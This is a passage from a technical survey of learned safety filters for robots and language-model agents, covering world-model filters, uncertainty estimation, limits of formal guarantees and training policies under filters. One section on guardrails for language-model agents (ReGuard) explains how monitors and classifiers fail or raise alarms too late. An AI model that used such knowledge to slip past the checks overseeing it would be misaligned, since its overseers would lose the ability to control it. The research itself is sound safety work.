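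For the open bag, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs on a real arm: 1,000 with random movements, 150 lifts without spills and 150 with spills. They then trained a deliberately bad task policy on demonstrations with an internally sealed bag, which taught it to lift the bag by the closed end. This policy alone spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often emptying most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur about 1% of the time.

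The filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a different table surface. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the Skittles bag in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder gave the bags similar representations, but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### Choosing the image encoder

The encoder for the bag was DINOv2, a vision model pre-trained on a large image collection. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five such encoders on four simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. They tested each encoder with fixed weights and with weights fine-tuned alongside the safety value, and they also trained encoders from scratch.

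Without fine-tuning, an encoder trained for the task could match or beat the ready-made ones. Fine-tuning made the filters substantially better at avoiding collisions, and DINOv2 did well on every task. But fine-tuning changes the latent state, so a world model trained on the old latent state no longer fits, and the filter has to score the proposed action directly with a critic Q(z, u) instead of predicting the next state. Tabbara and colleagues found that predicting the next state is probably better when the encoder suits the world model, and that the critic is probably better otherwise.

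### Describing the failure with a picture or in words

A safety filter trained to prevent one failure, such as a spill, doesn't prevent others, such as breaking a vase. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the failure with a picture of the situation to avoid. The failure set then contains every latent state whose similarity to the picture exceeds a calibrated threshold. Training uses images from the world model's dataset as example constraints, so one safety value function covers many possible failures.

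*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses written constraints such as "avoid the milk box". The vision-language part of π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, processes the constraint together with the camera images and the arm's own state. The average of its outputs, a list of 2,048 numbers, is the input to the safety value and the fallback. The same scene can therefore have different safety values under different constraints. When the filter rejects an action, it samples alternatives and uses the acceptable one closest to the original.

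The table shows results for one filter that handles all the constraints, tested on 50 simulated scenes per task. Success in the wiping task is the share of dirt removed.

| Task | Filter's input | Collisions (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a block | no filter | 76 | 100 |
| Grab a block | true state | 46 | 60 |
| Grab a block | images and text | 46 | 40 |
| Wipe a table | no filter | 84 | 62 |
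| Wipe a table | true state | 48 | 9 |
| Wipe a table | images and text | 72 | 6 |

The filter did better when the instruction named the next block to grasp when building a stack of three. The unfiltered controller always reached for the wrong block. With the filter, which used images and text, the robot grasped only correct blocks in 80% of runs.

A filter could also reduce collisions by avoiding every object, whatever the instruction. To test for this, Tabbara and colleagues put two objects in each scene, named one as the obstacle, and drove the arm towards each in turn. In the grabbing task, the arm hit the named object in 26% of runs and touched the other in 74%. With objects absent from the training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the instruction made little difference.

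### Compression that drops what matters

A colour camera can't measure temperature. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with an infrared camera, but in only three with just a colour camera.

The paper's remedy uses the infrared camera only in training. The world model receives colour images but has to predict infrared images too. The resulting filter, using only a colour camera, lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it acted early and at widely varying temperatures. The model had learned in training that lifting the pan reduces the risk, but the colour image still didn't show how hot the wax was.

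In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A model with only a camera predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor did so for only one such movement. Safety filters using each model were then calibrated to allow about 12% of spills, and each allowed 14% in tests. Because the camera could not show whether the bottle was empty, this calibration made the camera-only filter block many harmless pours. It permitted 18% of pours from an empty bottle, compared with 60% for the filter with the touch sensor.

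An encoder can also discard something plainly visible. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* tested this using a ball in a simulated maze with a movable block. The paper compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. It calibrated each filter to accept 2% of unsafe pushes.

| Where the safety labels enter | Pairs told apart (%) | Unsafe pushes accepted (%) | Unsafe pushes due to the block accepted (%) | Reachable goals reached (%) |
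|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a classifier on the world model | 0 | 1.8 | 15.3 | 39 |
| The world model's training as well | 10 | 2.1 | 11.6 | 32 |
| A separate encoder | 86 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 72 |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error. The block causes only a small share of the unsafe pushes, so the overall rate barely reflects how often two of the filters missed it. A classifier that uses the latent state cannot correct these misses, because it makes the same decision for any two scenes with the same latent state. The separate encoder works from the original image, so it can keep information that the world model discards.

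### Mistakes in the failure classifier

If the classifier misses a type of failure, the learned safety value won't account for it. Labelling images by hand is slow, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could do it for their language-conditioned filter. Eleven models labelled 500 images, half of which showed a violation of a written constraint.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall but detected only 56% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 86% but also flagged 64% of the harmless images. Two models classified every image as safe. The task may be hard partly because any disturbance of a named object counted as a violation, and a single image doesn't show where the object started. For training, Tabbara and colleagues therefore took the margin from the simulator's true distances, which a real robot doesn't have.

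### Predicted futures that are wrong

A world model predicts an outcome for every action, even one unlike any in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a world model was trained on data where a simulated car never drove into one of the failure regions. When such a drive was simulated inside the model, it predicted that the car would jump out of the region to a safe place. A safety value trained on this prediction would mark the approach to the region as safe.

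Their method, UNISafe, treats high model uncertainty as a failure in its own right. It trains an ensemble of extra networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where data was plentiful and disagree where it was scarce. UNISafe measures the disagreement u after removing the randomness that the networks themselves predict, and uses the margin

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling constant. The threshold ε comes from conformal calibration on held-out recordings. The fallback therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

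They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting states.

| Filter | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Unfinished (%) | Steps overridden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe, randomness not removed | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded runs in which a Jenga tower had collapsed, and UNISafe again prevented more failures than the filter that covers only known failures. The calibration limits how often UNISafe flags familiar situations, but not how many wrong predictions go unnoticed.

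The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle under UNISafe. It also crashed with the adaptive threshold of Huriot and colleagues, which compares the learned value with the network's own later estimates. The value and the estimates matched because they came from the same wrong model.

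Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Recent prediction errors set a radius, and the filter uses the lowest V within that radius of its next predicted state. On the slippery patch, the errors rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. They also tested filters on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato into a bin, feeding them outdated images. Their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter.

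This method reacts only after an error has appeared. It has a coverage theorem, but under the settings used for the simulated arm, the theorem allows the radius to be too small at 30% of steps, even in a long run. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead prepares for errors by training a disturbance that alters the world model's predictions, much as ISAACS trains an adversary.

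### Errors in the learned value

Reinforcement learning adds errors even when the encoder, classifier and world model are perfect. In the navigation test, the filter given the true state still failed from 4 of the 250 safe starts. In the language-conditioned tests, the robot still collided in 46% of grabbing runs and 48% of wiping runs with exact object positions and true distances, so better vision alone would not make those filters safe.

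### Why a proof about the learned model does not cover the real robot

The latent state for the open bag has 98,304 numbers, far too many for formal verification. Even a complete proof that V never falls below zero in the world model would not guarantee that the real system is safe, because the real system may not move to the predicted latent state, and a latent state with a non-negative value may represent an unsafe physical state.

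An extra margin can cover the first gap if the prediction error has a known bound. For the second gap, suppose the braking car's encoder keeps the distance to the wall but drops the speed. At 24 m from the wall, the true safety value is 17.75 m at 10 m/s and −1 m at 20 m/s, but the filter must treat both cases alike because their encodings are the same. A certificate computed for 10 m/s would need an extra margin of 18.75 m to cover 20 m/s as well.

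Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system for which no margin is large enough. Its latent model makes no errors and always classifies the state as safe, while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. This would happen with a pan that looks the same however hot it gets. The model would predict every image perfectly, so comparing its predictions with the images would not reveal the danger. They prove that no monitor that relies on the encoder's output can detect the failure in their system.

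They also show that a certificate does carry over if differences in the discarded quantities die out over time, as they would if a thermostat brought every pan to the same temperature. A barrier on the latent state then establishes real safety, provided it includes one margin for model error and another for how much safety varies among states that the encoder can't tell apart. But as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out, computing these margins requires the true state, which latent filters were meant to do without.

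### Guardrails for language-model agents

A language-model agent chooses actions, such as clicks or steering commands, based on a text description of its situation. Most guardrails for such agents classify the text and block anything that appears harmful. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing to act can itself cause harm, for example when the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, predicts whether the agent can still avoid failure and, if necessary, replaces its action with a safer one.

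| Part of the filter | Robot with cameras | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | encoded images | encoded text of recent observations and actions |
| Failure set | labelled images | simulated outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget |
| Dynamics | learned world model | simulator of the road, the shop or the user |
| Disturbance bound | none, or a learned substitute | none; the equation averages over possible responses |

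ReGuard is a language model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned with the discounted safety Bellman equation. It assigns a safety value to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. When it writes a replacement, it adds β times this value to the original model's score for each token. A larger β puts more weight on safety and less on natural wording. Pandya and colleagues group Karnik and Bansal's 2025 work on reachability inside a language model with methods that rely on signals from the text. ReGuard instead learns from what happens after the text takes effect.

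In the first experiment, the guardrail used a written description of the obstacles to steer a simulated car left, right or straight ahead. ReGuard reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%, compared with 85% and 13% for a filter that knew the true state. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, succeeded in 40%, but this is weak evidence about newer models. ReGuard's warnings were less reliable than its steering. It classified as safe 44% of the actions after which its own fallback failed.

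Without being retrained, ReGuard protected three language-model agents of different sizes and gave each a higher success rate than the other guardrails did. A classifier modelled on LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, had fewer failures, but only because the simulation stopped whenever the classifier raised an alarm. Adding a recovery policy to the classifier barely helped, because it checked only whether the next action would cause a failure and so often raised the alarm too late to recover.

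In a simulated shop, the agent had to bring the cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o. The small model from which ReGuard was built succeeded with five.

ReGuard also gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The advice reduced failures from 55% to 25% of runs, but a driver that listened only to urgent advice still failed in 57%. The true-state filter supplied the direction the car should turn, so the result measures how well ReGuard persuades the driver, not whether it can find the safe action.

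Pandya and colleagues note that training requires a simulator with reliable outcomes, which many language-model agent tasks lack. The learned value also has no disturbance bound, so it doesn't protect against responses that the simulator never produces. For example, if a real shop added a delivery charge at checkout, a cart that ReGuard had approved could exceed the budget.

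## Training a task policy under a safety filter

Engineers can add a filter to a finished task policy or train the policy with the filter in place. Filtering from the start protects the machine during training, when the policy makes most of its mistakes. It also changes what the policy learns, because each override alters the results the policy learns from.

### What a policy learns from an override

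Suppose the car is 26 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. The task policy proposes coasting, but the filter brakes instead. The learning algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state, so the engineer has to decide whether to store the proposed action or the executed one.

If the record contains the proposed action, coasting appears to slow the car to 19.2 m/s. Proposing to brake would have had the same result, so training gives the policy no incentive to brake. The policy comes to depend on the filter, and the car hits the wall when the filter is removed.

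If the record contains the executed action, it describes the car correctly, but the data contain no examples of coasting at 26 m. The network has to extrapolate from greater distances, where coasting saved time, so the policy may keep proposing it. Off-policy algorithms can use either the proposed or the executed action, because they can learn from another controller's behaviour. On-policy algorithms need the proposed action, because they learn from actions drawn from the current policy.

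Penalizing overrides encourages the policy to act safely by itself. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) subtracts α|u_task − u_exec|² from the reward, where u_task is the action the policy proposes and u_exec is the action after filtering, so larger corrections bring larger penalties. The penalty should be stored with the proposed action, because storing it with the executed one would teach the policy to avoid braking at 26 m.

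In theory, this penalty doesn't reduce the best achievable task reward, because the policy can propose the filter's action itself and avoid the penalty. But learners explore by varying their actions at random, which triggers many overrides near the boundary of the safe set. A large α can therefore drive the policy away from safe, useful states.

### Adding or removing the filter after training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured these effects on a simulated drone with 12 state variables that had to fly a figure of eight. Their filter searches at every step for a safe plan that changes the proposed action as little as possible. The filter-trained policies also began each episode in a state from which the filter could find such a plan. The highest possible return was 250. The table shows averages over five training runs.

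| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22 |

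Policies trained without a filter earned lower returns when one was added. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because the figure of eight extended slightly beyond the position limits and an unfiltered drone could follow it more closely. Policies trained with a filter and a small α almost completely failed without it. At α = 10 the return no longer depended on the filter, but safety still did, because every policy broke limits without the filter and none did with it.

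The best filter-trained policy scored only about 2% more than the best unfiltered one, much less than the variation between test flights. The benefit was clearer during training, when violations nearly disappeared and the policy passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer simulated steps than the learner with no filter or penalty. But each step took about five times as long to compute. The remaining violations occurred because the filter could exceed a limit, with a penalty, when it found no plan that met every limit.

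The same team then trained controllers in a more realistic simulator and flew them on a real drone, always with the filter on. The best filter-trained controller averaged 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 312 for an unfiltered learner with a violation penalty and 264 for one without. In this simulator, the drone still broke a limit in 2.7 to 11.9% of the filtered training steps. The team measured model errors as large as 0.127 but set the disturbance bound at 0.052 because of outliers, so the filter's guarantee didn't cover the largest errors.

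### Why a permissive filter costs nothing in the limit

Many researchers have reported that filtering hurts learning or limits final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that filtering doesn't have to do either. The paper considers problems where the probability of ever entering the failure set must be zero, and compares the best policy that meets this requirement with a policy trained under a filter.

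Call an action safe if every state it could lead to lies in the safe set. Oh and colleagues' theorem requires a perfect filter φ(x, u), which has two properties at every state in the safe set:

- It always outputs a safe action.
- It passes every safe action unchanged.

The second property makes the filter as permissive as possible. The basic override rule has both properties if V is exact. A barrier filter that slows the car from 45 m away has only the first property, because it also changes safe actions.

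The proof treats the filter as part of the machine:

1. For a given state and proposal, the filter always does the same thing. The learner therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fixed rules, and an algorithm that converges on such problems also converges here, if it still explores enough.
2. Let G(x) be the best achievable return from state x, R the reward and γ the discount factor. In the filtered problem, G(x) = max over all u of { R(x, φ(x, u)) + γ × expected G(next state) }.
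3. In the original problem, the policy may use only safe actions, so G(x) = max over safe u of { R(x, u) + γ × expected G(next state) }.
4. The filter never outputs an unsafe action, and it outputs any safe action that the policy proposes. The two maxima therefore cover the same set of actions, and the two equations are identical.
5. Because of the discount, the equation has only one solution. The best return under the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy.

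If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered problem, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided the same filter stays in place after training. The policy does not have to be given information about the filter or penalized for overrides. The theorem does not cover how long training takes.

### What a learned filter breaks

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which a learned filter isn't. False-unsafe errors remove safe actions from the maximum in step 2. Suppose a network understates the car's safety value by 3 m and the task is to park 1 m from the wall. The filter never lets the car come closer than 3 m, so the policy can't complete the task however long it trains. If the filter is still safe, the same proof shows that learning approaches the best policy within the smaller set of actions, which may be much worse than the best policy under a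 perfect filter.

False-safe errors cause the maximum to include unsafe actions, and training can make this worse because it favors actions that earn more reward. A policy rewarded for short journeys may learn to brake as late as the filter allows. With the network that overstates V by 10 cm, the car would then hit the wall on every approach.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set and that the rules stay fixed. The rules change if the filter updates itself during training, or if it follows a stored plan that isn't treated as part of the state.

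Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal among pillars, or circle quickly without crossing the surrounding walls. One filter was a value check. The other simulated the learned fallback for up to 100 steps, with a standstill as the target.

The simulation filter had no violations in five training runs on each of the two tasks. The value filter had some, but fewer than two unfiltered methods: CPO, which limited violations in expectation, and a method that ended the episode at a violation. The simulation filter's result depended on the simulator matching the training environment and on the obstacles staying still, so that a stopped robot remained safe.

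Both filtered learners reached final returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered ones. On the circling task, the learner with the simulation filter did considerably better than the rest. The filter made a good policy easier to find, but it can't have raised the best possible return, since an unfiltered policy could in principle take the same actions. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing attempts that would have ended at the wall. Kim and Kim's Deep QP Safety Filter also reduced failures during training without eliminating them.

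### Competitive games between robots

An opponent can exploit a policy that handles its filter badly, for example by provoking overrides. Wu and colleagues studied this with two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 m field, each trying to reach the other's touchdown line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. When the robots collide, the one closing in faster is at fault.

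The theorem extends to such games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy, then neither could gain by switching to any other safe policy in the original game. The result doesn't cover opponents willing to act unsafely.

S2C trains a safety filter with MAGICS, then trains task policies under that filter against current and past opponents. The table shows percentages from a tournament among nine entrants: S2C, four methods that learn safety and the task together, and those same four methods with S2C's filter added only at deployment.

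| Training method | Games won, no filter | Games won, with filter | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C, filter during training | – | 76.5 | – | 90.0 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 | 53.5 | 75.9 | 89.2 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 40.5 | 65.3 | 84.3 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 69.1 | 91.5 |

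Adding the filter at deployment made the other policies safer, but they still won far fewer games than S2C. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupted them often. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, the policy trained by ending episodes at violations won 68% of games without the filter and 46% with it, and its violation rate hardly changed.

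Each policy's exploitability was the strongest tournament opponent's share of wins against it minus that opponent's share of losses. This was 0.11 for S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the others. These figures are lower bounds, because no opponent in the tournament had trained specifically to beat the finished policy. In a test against an opponent trained that way, the gameplay filter lost 97% of its games.

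S2C still broke a safety rule in 10% of simulated games. On a real robot facing a human, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials as attacker, with two violations, and in 7 of 10 as defender, with one. The best competing method succeeded in 5 of 10 trials as attacker, with four violations, and in 6 of 10 as defender, with two. Ten trials per role are too few to show which method is better, although the human moved faster on average against S2C. CPO had no violations as defender, but it never stopped the human from scoring.

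### Learning on a real robot

In all these experiments, the policies trained in simulation. Training on the machine itself exposes the filter to errors in its model. *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a filter that starts from an approximate model and becomes more cautious where the robot's motion departs from that model in ways that affect safety. "Shield" is another name for such a filter, though Oh and colleagues reserve the term for filters computed on a simplified model with finitely many states.

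The method works with any off-policy algorithm. Lu and colleagues used it to train a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, and report that learning needed "minimal human intervention". Without a count of rescues and collisions, this result shows that the approach is feasible but not how safe it is. Oh and colleagues' theorem requires fixed rules, so it doesn't apply while the filter is adapting.

*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (2025) addresses hidden properties, such as friction and mass distribution, that can change between episodes. In its experiments, violations fell significantly, including under conditions outside the training range, but some still occurred.

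A robot that never crashes may still need a person to carry it back to the start after every episode, or to rescue it when its battery runs out. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde et al., 2025) therefore uses a reach-avoid value that depends on the time left. The value is non-negative if the robot can still be in a chosen reset area at the deadline without failing on the way. For example, a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s in open space can be up to 10 m from the area when 10 seconds remain, but only 1 m away when one second remains. The filter uses this value as a barrier and interferes more as the deadline approaches.

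As with other reach-avoid targets, the robot must be able to stay safely in the reset area, as it can at a charging station.

They tested the method on a simulated cart that learned to swing up a pole in 15-second episodes. The cart had to stay within a stretch of track, and the pole had to avoid a range of angles on one side.

| Filter during training | Unsafe episodes (%) | Ends in the reset area |
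|---|---|---|
| None | 99.44 | no |
| Avoids failure only | 0.56 | no |
| Reach-avoid, simulator resets the cart | 0.07 | yes |
| Reach-avoid, next episode starts where the last one ended | 0.00 | yes |

The 0.07% is about one episode in 1,400. The comparison with no filter exaggerates the filter's benefit, because the unfiltered learner received no penalty or other signal when it entered a forbidden region. In the last row, which is the more useful result, the cart learned without any outside reset and earned rewards close to those of the unfiltered learner.

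No human had to intervene, but the experiment involved no physical robot, and the system had only four state variables and known equations of motion. Begzadić and colleagues propose DeepReach for larger systems and acknowledge that a policy trained with the filter still needs it after training.
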